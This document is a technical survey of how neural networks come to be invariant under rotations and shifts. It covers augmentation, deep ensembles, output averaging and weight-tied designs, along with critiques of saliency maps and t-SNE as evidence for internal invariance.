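Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, prove the same for neural networks. A deep ensemble consists of many networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights, and its prediction is the mean of theirs. The proof assumes infinitely many members, each infinitely wide, trained with squared error on every transformed copy from a finite group. It relies on the neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x, x')$, which measures how strongly a training step on input $x'$ changes the output for input $x$. In an infinitely wide network this kernel stays fixed during training, and the mean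 prediction has an exact formula:

$$\bar f_t(x) = \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\eta\,\Theta(X, X)\,t}\right)Y$$

Here $X$ stands for all the training inputs and $Y$ for their targets. For the four-input model, $\Theta(x, x')$ is the dot product of the two inputs, so $\Theta(X, X)$ is the identity matrix and $\Theta(x, X)$ is $(x_1, x_2)$. The formula then reduces to the one above, even at finite width.

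The proof has three steps:

1. Transforming both inputs leaves the kernel unchanged, so $\Theta(gx, gx') = \Theta(x, x')$. This is the version for fully connected networks. In convolutional networks the kernel also has image positions, and these move with the transformation.
2. A fully augmented training set contains every copy of every example, so applying $g$ to it only shuffles it. Together with step 1, this means that shuffling the rows of the matrix $\Theta(X, X)$ has the same effect as shuffling its columns in the matching way. A shuffle can therefore move past every kernel term in the formula.
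3. Now put $gx$ into the formula. The transformation becomes a shuffle of the training examples, moves past the kernel terms and ends up acting on the targets $Y$. All copies of an example have the same target, so the shuffle changes nothing, and $\bar f_t(gx) = \bar f_t(x)$.

In the four-input example, the swap exchanges $x_1$ and $x_2$, and both targets are 1.

No step requires $x$ to resemble the training data, so the ensemble is invariant on every possible input and at every stage of training, including before it begins. But at that point the mean prediction is zero for every input, and after training the four-input mean model still gives 0 for (0, 0, 1, 0) because it has learned nothing about input 3.

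Real ensembles have finitely many members of limited width. Gerken and Kessel trained up to 10,000 networks to predict the energy of a five-by-five grid of magnetic spins, which stays the same when the grid is rotated. On inputs far from the training data, the predictions of individual networks varied across the four rotations by 82% of a typical energy. For the largest ensembles of wide networks, the mean prediction varied by only about 0.8%. Averaging 10,000 independent errors would reduce them by a factor of 100, almost exactly the improvement here. So the symmetry seems to come from averaging networks that are individually far from invariant.

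They also trained convolutional networks on rotated pictures of clothing and tested them on digits. They counted how many images in each orbit received the same label as the unrotated one. With four rotations, an ensemble of 100 networks averaged 3.85 out of 4, and single networks averaged 3.41. The unrotated image always agrees with itself, so about 95% of the other three copies agreed for the ensemble and about 80% for single networks. With 16 rotations, the ensemble averaged 15.24 and single networks 12.77. A weight-tied network averaged 15.08 rather than 16 because turning a pixel image by 22.5 degrees requires interpolation, which slightly breaks even a built-in symmetry.

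### Why the ensemble result does not need infinite width

Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, remove most of the restrictions. Their theorem covers networks of any width, infinite groups such as all rotations, and ordinary training with random batches and random augmentation. It still concerns the exact mean over all possible training runs, and it has two main conditions:

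- Each set of starting weights must be as likely as its transformed version. The usual random starting weights satisfy this for most architectures.
- The architecture must be closed under the group. If a network is allowed, the network with all its filters turned must be allowed too.

Like Shahverdi and colleagues' argument, the proof rotates the filters instead of the image. The augmented loss covers all rotations of each image, so it is the same for any weights and their rotated version, and the gradients at the two are rotated copies of each other. Two training runs that start from rotated copies of the same weights must therefore also end at rotated copies. If all starting weights are as likely as their rotated versions, the same is true of the final weights, and the asymmetries cancel in the mean.

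The four-input model needs only two members for this. One starts with $w_3 = 0.3$ and $w_4 = -0.2$, and the other starts with those two values swapped. Training takes them to (1, 1, 0.3, −0.2) and (1, 1, −0.2, 0.3), and their mean, (1, 1, 0.05, 0.05), is exactly invariant. The starting weights do not need to average to zero, as long as the members are paired in this way.

Each member of such an ensemble has an equally likely partner with rotated weights, which computes on the original image whatever the member computes on the rotated image. Rotating the image therefore moves the activations from one network to another, just as it moves them from one filter to another in a weight-tied layer. If every partner is present, the ensemble as a whole is invariant internally as well as in its outputs, even if its individual members are not. An ordinary finite ensemble is only approximately invariant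 internally because it lacks exact partners for its members.

The same argument guarantees much less for a single network. If the network's starting weights equal their own turned version, training on the exact augmented loss keeps them that way. In the example, a model that starts with $w_1 = w_2$ and $w_3 = w_4$ stays invariant throughout training. But random starting weights almost never have this property, and the proof does not show that training moves an asymmetric network towards symmetry.

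Nordenfors and Flinth tested the conditions with ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks, trained on digits rotated by random quarter-turns. One ensemble used filters whose shape stays the same after a quarter-turn. On average, it gave the same label to 3.97 of the 4 rotated copies of each digit, and to 3.89 of the 4 copies of each unfamiliar greyscale photograph. Another ensemble used an asymmetric filter shape, which violates the closure condition and made the starting weights asymmetric. It averaged 3.91 on digits and 3.66 on photographs. On the photographs, the divergence between its predicted probabilities for different rotations was about 16 times as large as the first ensemble's.

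The second ensemble also became more invariant during training, which the theorem gives no reason to expect, since the ensemble's starting weights violated the first condition. Training may therefore move the whole collection of networks towards a symmetric distribution, but this remains unproved. Even the ensemble that met both conditions was never exactly invariant, because averaging 1,000 networks gives only an estimate of the true mean.

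### Using only some of the transformations

Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, calculate how many transformations are enough when training cannot include the whole group. Their model is a classical one called a projection estimator. It writes the unknown function as a weighted sum of $r$ fixed basis functions and estimates each weight with an average over the data. Let $r_{\text{inv}}$ be the number of independent invariant functions that such sums can form. With $n$ samples and a random set of $|S|$ transformations, the expected squared error (beyond what the basis itself cannot represent) is at most of the order of

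$$\frac{r_{\text{inv}}}{n} + \frac{r}{n\,|S|}.$$

The first term is the error that would remain with full augmentation, and the second comes from using only some of the transformations. The size of the group does not appear in either term. Once $|S|$ reaches about $r / r_{\text{inv}}$, the second term is no larger than the first, and adding more transformations reduces the error only slightly.

For example, suppose the model is a linear function of 30 numbers plus a constant, and the group contains every reordering of the numbers. The model has 31 basis functions, but its invariant functions are all combinations of just two, the constant and the sum of the 30 numbers, so $r / r_{\text{inv}}$ is $31/2 = 15.5$. About 16 random reorderings therefore achieve the same accuracy as all $30!$ reorderings, up to a constant factor. Richer models benefit less. If the basis functions can give every copy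 in every orbit its own value, and no transformation other than the identity leaves an input unchanged, then $r / r_{\text{inv}}$ equals the size of the group.

Reusing one random set of transformations for many tasks increases the number needed by only a logarithmic factor. Exact invariance can require far more. Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that for a finite group and a sufficiently rich set of functions, only averaging over the whole group makes every function invariant. For simpler sets of functions, fewer transformations can be enough, which is why a finite grid of rotations works for polynomial models. A model can therefore be as accurate as it would be with full augmentation and still not be invariant, so a good test score is weak evidence that the model is invariant.

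These proofs use the fact that a projection estimator depends linearly on its training data, which a deep network does not. Results for more general models usually concern test error instead of symmetry. For instance, *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) bounds the expected gap between training and test error for models trained with augmentation. It finds that transformations that move inputs further make the model depend less on individual examples, but also take the training data further from the real data. A network could satisfy such a bound and still process every rotation differently.

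### Averaging the outputs as well

For a projection estimator, augmenting the data and averaging the outputs over the same transformations give the same function. For most other models the two methods give different functions, and averaging gives the stronger guarantee of invariance. For example, the four-input model has trained weights (1, 1, 0.3, −0.2). Averaging its outputs for $x$ and the swapped $x$ gives a model with weights (1, 1, 0.05, 0.05), which is invariant everywhere and still fits the training data perfectly.

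Lyle and colleagues prove that with a convex loss, averaging the outputs over the whole group never increases the augmented loss, because the loss of a mean prediction is at most the mean of the losses. They recommend averaging at prediction time even for models trained with augmentation.

Averaging inside the training loss has a side effect, however. When Lyle and colleagues trained convolutional networks this way on rotated clothing pictures, the loss of the averaged output fell while the loss of the individual outputs rose. The networks had come to depend on the averaging. The four-input model shows how this can happen. If training averages the two outputs first and only then compares them with the target, the loss is

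$$\left(\frac{w_1 + w_2}{2} - 1\right)^2.$$

The weights 1.7 and 0.3 now give the same loss as 1 and 1. Gradient descent always moves both weights by the same amount, so any initial difference between them remains. Ordinary augmentation would remove that difference, because it computes a separate loss for each copy.

This matters for interpreting *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026). Theory predicts that building in a symmetry with $n$ elements reduces the data a model needs by a factor of about $n$, and Adly set out to measure this exchange rate. The networks classify points on a flat ring, where two classes alternate like petals in a pattern that repeats $n$ times around the circle. Each network has two hidden layers of 32 units. Adly measures the smallest training set with which at least three of five training runs reach 80% accuracy.

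With $n = 12$, a network that averages its outputs over all 12 rotations, during training and afterwards, needed 400 samples, while a plain network needed 6,400. Theory predicts a factor of 12, and the measured factor was 16. How the advantage grows with $n$ is much less certain. Theory predicts that it grows in proportion to $n$, an exponent of 1. Adly's main estimate of the exponent was 1.28, but a replication gave about 0.5, with an interval from −0.63 to 1.72. The evidence is clearer that averaging over the wrong symmetry hurts. Networks that averaged over rotations by 0.7 times the correct angle needed more data than plain networks for every $n$ from 3 upwards, and with $n = 12$ they never reached the target.

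The study also includes a network that uses rotated copies during training but receives only one copy at prediction time. The table shows how many samples each network needed in the replication, where the largest training set had 3,200 samples. A dash means the network never reached the target.

| Number of rotations $n$ | Plain network | Built-in averaging | Rotations in training only | Rotations in training, averaging at prediction |
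|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 3,200 | 50 |
| 4 | 200 | 50 | — | 50 |
| 6 | 800 | 100 | — | 100 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 800 | — | 800 |
| 12 | 3,200 | 1,600 | — | 1,600 |

The network with rotations only in training does much worse than the plain network, which was trained without rotated copies. Averaging at prediction time at first appears to fix this completely. But the gap would be strange if the rotated copies were simply extra examples with correct labels.

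Adly averaged the logits of the copies inside the training loss, which is also how the network with built-in averaging is trained. Averaging at prediction time then makes the two networks identical, which is why their accuracy curves matched to the last bit. The failure in the fourth column is the side effect that Lyle and colleagues saw. A network trained only to be right on average over an orbit can be wrong on the individual copies. The comparison did not include ordinary augmentation, which uses a separate loss for each copy.

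## Same answers by different routes: the rotated-digit experiment

None of these theorems covers a single nonlinear network trained with ordinary augmentation. Moskalev and colleagues studied that case experimentally, comparing networks that had learned from augmented data to recognise transformed digits with networks that had the symmetry built in.

They trained on 10,000 MNIST digits, excluding the 9s, tested on another 50,000, and padded every image to 36 by 36 pixels. One experiment used four rotations, in steps of 90 degrees. Another used three horizontal shifts, with pixels that left one side of the image re-entering on the other. At a width of 36 pixels, three such shifts form a group only if each step is 12 pixels.

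The augmented network is a five-layer perceptron, in which every unit of a layer connects to every unit of the next. It has 128 units per hidden layer and about 230,000 parameters, about 166,000 of which connect the 1,296 pixels to the first hidden layer. A perceptron's architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours, so a quarter-turn is one of many reorderings of its inputs. The comparison network has the weight-tied first layer, which makes its output exactly invariant.

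Moskalev and colleagues trained both kinds of network for 300 passes through the data, with random transformations. With a new draw in each pass, each digit appears about 75 times in each of the four orientations, so orientations missing from training cannot explain any asymmetry in the result.

### Comparing saliency maps across an orbit

Moskalev and colleagues call their comparison of saliency maps "saliency invariance similarity". For an image $x$ and a rotation $g$, it works as follows:

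1. Compute integrated gradients for the target class and take absolute values. A pixel then counts the same whether it raises or lowers the score of that class.
2. Set every value below 90% of the map's maximum to zero.
3. Blur the map slightly with a Gaussian filter three pixels wide. The result is the saliency map $m(x)$.
4. Do the same for the rotated image and turn its map back, which gives $g^{-1}m(gx)$.
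5. Compute the cosine similarity of the two maps:

$$\frac{m(x)\cdot g^{-1}m(gx)}{\|m(x)\|\;\|g^{-1}m(gx)\|}$$

The final score is the average over images and rotations. The maps have no negative values, so the score lies between 0 (no overlap) and 1 (the same pattern). An unrotated image always scores 1 against itself. If the average included that comparison as one of four equally weighted orientations, no network could score below 0.25. One published score is 0.17, so the average presumably covers only the three nonzero rotations.

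The threshold in step 2 makes the measure very strict, because the score compares the locations of a few peaks and ignores most of the map. Suppose three pixels far apart have the values 10, 8.8 and 3 in one map and 8.8, 10 and 3 in the other. The maps have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but the threshold keeps only the pixel with the value 10 in each. Those are different pixels, so the similarity drops to 0. The blur raises the score only when the remaining pixels are close together. Two single pixels in the same row score 0.70 if they are adjacent, 0.21 if they are two apart, and 0 at any greater distance.

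### The results

| Transformations | Network | Accuracy | Probability error | Logit error | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations | Augmented | 94.0% | 0.3 | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Rotations | Weight-tied | 94.6% | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Shifts | Augmented | 96.2% | 0.1 | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Shifts | Weight-tied | 96.6% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

The two kinds of network are almost equally accurate. For rotations, their accuracy differs by 0.6 percentage points, and the augmented network's accuracy varied by about 0.5 points across its four training runs. Their logit error and saliency similarity, however, differ greatly.

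The augmented network's probabilities are not quite invariant either. If a network is certain about an upright digit, an error of 0.3 nats means that it gives the same class a probability of only 74% when the digit is rotated. The average error could also be 0.3 nats if most pairs of images agree almost perfectly and 4% of them disagree by 7.5 nats each. This second pattern is plausible, since the network misclassifies 6% of its test images.

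The logit error looks far larger. If 98.6 is an average over pairs of images, a typical logit changes by about 4.7 when the digit is rotated. Changes of this size can leave the probabilities almost the same. For example, a network might give an upright 7 a logit of 15 for the correct class and 0 for each of the other eight, and give the same 7 on its side a logit of 29 for the correct class and 0 for each of the others. The logit error is half of 14 squared, or 98. But the network assigns the correct class a probability above 99.999% in both cases, so the probability error is about 0.00003 nats.

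The logit error depends on the size of the logits, so it is hard to judge whether 98.6 is large. Doubling all of a network's logits quadruples the logit error without changing any of the network's labels. Moskalev and colleagues do not report how large the logits were. In one experiment they divided the error by the squared size of the logits, but only as a training penalty. The same problem affects the comparison between rotations and shifts, since 98.6 and 50.8 come from different networks.

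However, an error of exactly zero means the same thing at every scale. An internally invariant network would give every copy of a digit the same logits. The logits here differ, so **the augmented network is not internally invariant**. This conclusion does not depend on saliency maps, but how far the network is from invariance remains uncertain.

Duan and Montúfar used a measure that avoids the problem of scale. They compare each output with the mean output $\bar f(x)$ over the orbit and average

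$$\left(1 - \frac{f(gx)}{\bar f(x)}\right)^2$$

over the rotations, so doubling all outputs changes nothing. (The ratio explodes when the mean is close to zero, but they report medians, which limits the damage.) They trained two-layer nonlinear networks on the same task with smaller images and squared error. The scaled error was much smaller with 7 hidden units than with 15, and it was smaller with 5,000 training images than with 1,000. If this trend continues, the 128-unit layers of Moskalev and colleagues make invariance harder to learn, and more than 10,000 digits might have brought their networks closer to it.

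### What the feature plot can show

Moskalev and colleagues also plotted the features of the last hidden layer in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. Different orientations of a single digit could land far apart, although they stayed within the region of their class.

If the features were equal, the four orientations would normally appear at almost the same spot, so the plot agrees with the logit error. But distances in a t-SNE plot are unreliable. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that data with clear clusters and data with hardly any can produce exactly the same plot. For each point, t-SNE turns the squared distance $d^2$ to every other point into a weight $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$ and divides it by the sum of the weights. Adding the same constant to all squared distances multiplies every weight by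 the same factor, which the division cancels.

For example, one point may have two neighbours at distances 1 and 3, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 to every squared distance in the dataset turns these into 101 and 109, and the distances become 10.05 and 10.44. The plot is the same, although the farther neighbour was three times as far away as the nearer one and is now only 4% farther. Bergam and colleagues also prove that tiny changes to some datasets can produce completely different plots.

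So the plot cannot show whether rotating a 7 changes its features much more or only slightly more than replacing it with another upright 7. The distances between the original 128-number feature vectors would answer this, but Moskalev and colleagues do not report them.

### Why training may stop short of invariance

Moskalev and colleagues attribute their result to the loss. Once every orientation of a digit lies inside the region of the correct class, the network has done what the task requires, and nothing in the loss appears to push the orientations closer together.

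The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. For the upright 7, with a logit of 15, this loss is about 0.0000024, and the gradient for each logit is no larger. For the 7 on its side, with a logit of 29, the loss and gradients are even smaller. Training therefore has almost nothing left to correct, even though the two logits differ by 14. Squared error instead sets a fixed target for each output, so a network that fits those targets perfectly has equal outputs for all copies of a training image.

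This explains how a network can stay asymmetric, but not why it becomes asymmetric. Duan and Montúfar repeated their experiment on linear networks with cross-entropy, a loss their theorem does not cover, and the weights again converged to nearly invariant values. So cross-entropy alone does not prevent invariance, and the flexibility of a nonlinear network probably matters too.

Timing could also matter, since even the linear networks became less symmetric before they became more symmetric. Moskalev and colleagues kept the version of each network with the best validation accuracy, which may not be the most symmetric one. They do not report how the logit error changed during training.

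### From digits to clothing

An asymmetric network can still be useful if its outputs stay invariant on new data. To test this, Moskalev and colleagues moved gradually from digits to Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They left out one clothing category, so both datasets had nine classes. With $D_1$ for the digits and $D_2$ for the clothing, they tested the networks on the blend

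$$(1-\beta)D_1 + \beta D_2$$

for increasing values of $\beta$. They measured the probability error and the share of the original accuracy that remained.

The augmented networks' invariance fell quickly, even when the blend was still mostly digits. The weight-tied networks stayed invariant, which weight tying guarantees, and kept more of their accuracy.

The probability error probably increases rapidly for two reasons. On unfamiliar images, the augmented network may change its answer more often when the image is rotated, and each change may add a large error because the network is overconfident. Suppose a rotation moves the highest logit from one of nine classes to another, and the other logits are 0. The error is about 4.7 nats if the highest logit is 5, but 15 nats if it is 15, even though the label changes in the same way. Counting changed labels, as Gerken and Kessel did for their ensembles,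 would separate the two causes.

Duan and Montúfar found no such collapse. They trained their two-layer networks on digits and then tested them on random noise, which resembles digits even less than shirts do. The scaled error did not increase significantly, and they call the learned invariance "fairly robust". Their networks were much smaller and used squared error, and they measured invariance differently, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together, they show that the rapid loss of invariance doesn't happen in every network trained with augmentation.

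### Are saliency maps good evidence?

The saliency similarity of 0.17 is the most striking number in the study, but also the most disputable, because researchers have argued for years about whether saliency maps describe what a network does.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change completely. Maps from guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients, did not change. For integrated gradients maps with signed values, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same drop after randomizing only the last layer. Integrated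 gradients maps that used absolute values stayed similar, and a viewer could still make out the object.

This happens because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. On a digit, that distance is largest where there is ink, so the map tends to look like the digit whatever the network has learned. For example, if four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1 and the baseline is 0, two unrelated networks with average gradients (3, −2, 1, −2) and (−1, 4, −2, 1) give the maps (0, 0, 1, −2) and (0, 0, −2, 1). The cosine similarity of these maps is −0.8, but it becomes 0.8 when the signs are dropped, which makes nearly opposite explanations look alike.

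Moskalev and colleagues used absolute values on digits, the setting where this problem is worst. But the problem raises the similarity score, because the maps of all four orientations follow the same ink. It would be a reason to distrust a high score, though it cannot explain a low one.

Noise would lower the similarity between the maps of an upright and a sideways 7, even if the network treated both in nearly the same way. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a map of pure random noise passes the randomization test with an excellent score, because two noise maps are never similar. They note that the gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, and that integrated gradients inherits some of this noise.

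The weight-tied network's perfect score does not rule this out. It shows that the procedure itself, including the choice of baseline, creates no mismatch. But the network computes an exactly invariant function, so any noise in its gradients rotates with the image.

In a network that is only nearly invariant, a small asymmetry in the output can mean a large asymmetry in the gradient. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by up to 10. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path, which smooths out part of this effect. Its values must also add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, but this constrains only their total, so a gain at one pixel can offset a loss at another.

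Experiments on larger networks showed this kind of fragility. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained convolutional networks on randomly shifted heartbeat recordings and pictures of clothing. The networks' predictions were almost invariant, but their saliency maps clearly failed to shift with the input. In another network, the predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training while the gradients lost their symmetry. Moskalev and colleagues found the same pattern using the same cosine similarity, but with a threshold. They treat the mismatch as evidence about the network, while Crabbé and van der Schaar treat it as a weakness of saliency methods.

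A theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) supports the more cautious reading. It covers integrated gradients and applies to any sufficiently flexible class of models, including ordinary ReLU networks. Two such models can have completely different saliency values for a feature and still respond identically to changes in that feature near the image, or have the same values and respond differently. One reason is that integrated gradients also depends on how the model behaves along the path from the baseline to the image, so the mismatch in saliency values between two orientations of a 7 could come entirely from the dimmed digits along that path.

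There is no agreed test that could settle the matter. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomization test depends on the data and the task, and notes that nobody knows what the "correct" map would be. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the randomization test, but without the image-similarity score that Binder and colleagues criticised. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several non-equivalent definitions of a faithful explanation. The main alternative is to alter the pixels that a map marks as important and see how the output changes, but *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that the result depends on how many pixels are altered at a time and what replaces them.

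The score of 0.17 also lacks a reference point. A digit covers about 150 pixels. If each map kept one of them at random, the expected similarity would be about 0.05, and it would be higher for maps that keep several. So the maps for different orientations are little more similar than unrelated maps would be. It would help to compare the maps that two separately trained networks produce for the same upright digit. If their similarity were also about 0.17, a quarter-turn would change the map about as much as retraining the network does.

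Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly instead of relying on saliency maps. For example, one could erase the bar of a 7 in all four orientations and compare how much the probability of "7" falls each time. If it fell by half for the upright digit and not at all for the sideways one, the network would be relying on different parts of the digit in those two orientations.

### Separate features for each orientation?

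Moskalev and colleagues write that the network learns a separate set of features for each orientation. This is a stronger claim than that the network is asymmetric, and their measurements do not establish it. A network could use almost the same hidden units for all four orientations, with slightly uneven weights, and still have different logits and mismatched saliency maps.

Their choice of network also limits the conclusion. They tested one small perceptron design and name other architectures, kinds of data and training methods as open questions. Nothing in a perceptron's design relates the four orientations, so it has to learn each one from the data, which may encourage separate features. A convolutional network shares its filters across positions, so it starts with part of the structure that a perceptron has to learn.

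Switching off the hidden units that matter most for upright digits would test the claim directly. If the network has separate features for upright and sideways digits, its accuracy on sideways digits should remain largely intact.

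## Whether learned invariance carries over to unfamiliar inputs

As digits blended into clothing, the augmented networks of Moskalev and colleagues quickly lost their invariance, while the weight-tied networks kept it. Results like this suggest an argument about the inside of a network:

1. An internally invariant network stays invariant on inputs it has never seen.
2. Networks trained with augmentation often lose their invariance on such inputs.
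3. So these networks are not internally invariant, and what they learned is specific to their training data.

If this argument works, we can learn about a network's internals without inspecting them. Most experiments test how often networks trained with data augmentation lose their invariance. But it is not obvious that internal invariance must carry over to new inputs.

### Does internal invariance have to carry over?

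Invariance carries over to unfamiliar inputs in a weight-tied network, because turning an image only moves the responses around, whether the image shows a digit, a shirt or noise. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, call a system "fully" invariant to shifts if it gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy. One example is a classifier that uses only an image's power spectrum (the strength of each spatial frequency), which shifting does not change. A "partially" invariant system is invariant only for patterns that appeared in training or similar ones.

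Their example of partial invariance is a support vector machine trained on shifted copies. This classifier compares an image with selected training examples. Its invariance is partial only if training omits some shifts, as random crops do. If training includes every shift in a group, and shifting two images together doesn't change their similarity, the machine is invariant on every input. This follows from the argument for linear models, because a support vector machine is mathematically a linear model with a penalty on large weights.

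A network can also be internally invariant on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. For example, a network may turn each digit upright before classifying it. The turning step works on any image, but the network may have learned to estimate which way is up from digits alone. Given an upright shirt and the same shirt on its side, it may turn them to two different poses and then give them different labels.

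*FoCAL*, a method in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025), works in a similar way. It searches for the version of an input that looks most typical, using what large pretrained models have learned about images. It needs no special training or architecture and handles changes of viewpoint and lighting as well as rotation. But a patch of random noise has no typical orientation, so the search has no basis for choosing one.

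If a network loses its invariance on unfamiliar inputs, that invariance does not follow from the network's structure. It could still come from a shared mechanism with one part that fails on those inputs.

### Shifts by one pixel

The best-known evidence of such losses comes from an older generation of image classifiers. Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and tested whether shifting each by one pixel changed the labels predicted by three common convolutional networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. The networks had all trained on random crops, so they had been equally likely to see an image and its shifted copy. The shift changed 5% to 14% of the predicted labels when the test images were crops like those in training, and 11% to 29% when Azulay and Weiss instead shrank each photograph and placed it on a black background.

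One cause is the architecture. Convolutional layers would preserve shifts exactly, but many of them subsample, meaning they keep only some positions of their output. If a feature map is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the next layer receives only the first and third positions, it gets 0 and 1. After a shift by one place, the map is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the next layer gets 0 and 0. In one of the networks, the subsampling steps combine to a factor of 60 in each direction, so the architecture guarantees invariance for only one shift in 3,600.

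The rest of the invariance has to be learned, and Azulay and Weiss tested which images it covers. They scored how typical each test image is by comparing its features with those of the ten most similar training images. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical images, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time, even though all of these images were crops of the kind used in training. Some images are much more typical than others because of photographers' habits. For example, almost every Tibetan terrier in ImageNet appears as a centred close-up of the face.

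Networks are also less confident about atypical images, and an uncertain prediction changes more easily. This probably explains only part of the pattern. The average change in the top class's probability follows the same pattern as the label changes, even though this change is small when two classes are nearly tied. Typicality also seems to predict the changes better than confidence does.

In a smaller experiment, Azulay and Weiss varied the augmentation used to train ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. One network was trained without augmentation, one on pictures shrunk and shifted on a black background, and one on pictures enlarged and cropped. Augmentation made the networks less sensitive to one-pixel shifts mainly at the picture sizes used in training. Azulay and Weiss also trained a smaller convolutional network without subsampling. It stayed perfectly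 invariant on shrunken pictures, which it was not trained on, and its accuracy of about 80% was similar to that of a version with subsampling.

So the learned invariance was limited to certain sizes, even for familiar objects. A rule such as "ignore position" would not have this limit. Newer architectures have not removed the problem. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) redesigns the vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, to handle shifts of less than a pixel. Under small shifts chosen to cause errors, including shifts that imitate camera movement, the redesigned model was consistently more accurate than ordinary vision Transformers.

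### From digits to clothing

Lyle and colleagues trained fully connected networks to recognise rotated digits and tested their invariance on images of clothing. As the networks learned, their outputs varied less across rotated copies of the same digit but more across rotated copies of the same clothing image.

The size of the increase is hard to interpret because variance also grows as a network becomes more confident. An untrained network might give each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1 however a shirt is turned, so its variance is near zero even though it has learned nothing about rotation. If training changes one class's probabilities for the four rotations to 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, their variance is 0.12. Some of the increase may therefore come from growing confidence. But the same networks also became more confident about digits, and their variance on digits fell.

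The variance on clothing also differed much more between training runs than the variance on digits. We would expect this if training determines how the network responds to turned digits but leaves its response to turned clothing largely dependent on the random starting weights, as it did with $w_3$ and $w_4$ in the four-input model. This explanation also fits the ensemble results, where averaging many networks restored invariance on unfamiliar inputs.

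### From common classes to rare ones

Clothing differs from digits in many ways at once. A narrower test is to keep the dataset fixed and check whether invariance learned on some classes extends to others. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) did this in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, using Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They removed images until the training set had 7,864, with 4,828 in the largest class and five in the smallest. They repeated this with 30 random orderings of the classes to separate the effect of class size from the effect of the characters.

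They then rotated every image once by a random angle, imitating a dataset where objects naturally occur in all orientations. This is not augmentation, because the network sees only one version of each image. Two other versions of the dataset varied background brightness and stroke thickness. After training, Zhou and colleagues applied new transformations to test images and measured the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities before and after.

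For all three transformations, the divergence was larger for smaller classes. Showing the rare classes more often late in training reduced the divergence but did not remove the trend. The trend also appeared in a test where every class had the same number of original characters and only the number of transformed versions differed, so it depends largely on how many transformations the network has seen for a class.

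Augmenting every class with the real transformation can supply the missing variety. When stroke thickness varied, networks trained with resampling averaged 39.5% accuracy across classes, and adding random thickness changes to every class raised this to 53.6%. Zhou and colleagues also trained a separate model, without class labels, to imitate the transformations in the data. Augmenting with its outputs gave 49.2%. The training set therefore contained enough information to learn a transformation that applies to every class, but the classifiers did not make full use of it.

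### One missing pose

Zhou and colleagues left open why this happens. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) offers an explanation based on a simpler test. Perin and Deny rotated MNIST digits by eight angles and trained networks on every rotation of nine digit classes, but left out the upright pose of the tenth. A perceptron, a convolutional network and a vision Transformer all did well on ordinary test images but much worse on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help.

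Their theory uses the same infinitely wide networks as Gerken and Kessel's proof. At the end of training, the exponential term in the formula for the mean prediction vanishes, so the mean prediction depends only on the training targets and the kernel $\Theta$, which here measures the similarity between images. For example, suppose two digits, A and B, each have two poses, and the kernel between any image and itself is 1. Training includes both poses of B, with the target −1, but only one pose of A, with the target 1. The table gives the prediction for the missing pose of A under two sets of invented similarities.

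| Similarity between two poses of the same digit | Similarity between A and B | Prediction for the missing pose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.47 (correct) |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.82 (wrong) |

In the bottom row, the missing pose of A resembles B more than it resembles the other pose of A, so the prediction is wrong. Both poses of B have the same label in the training set, but the formula does not apply this pattern to A. The same can happen with real digits. Perin and Deny note that an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

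The theory also explains why the networks did better when training included more angles. With eight angles, the nearest remaining poses are 45 degrees from the missing one, but with 36 they would be only 10 degrees away. The missing image then resembles its neighbours, so the networks succeed without needing a general rule about rotation.

This is consistent with the theorem that infinite ensembles are invariant on every input, because the proof assumes that the training set includes every pose. Rotating such a set only reorders its examples. If one pose is missing, rotation moves the gap to another pose and so changes the set, and the proof no longer applies.

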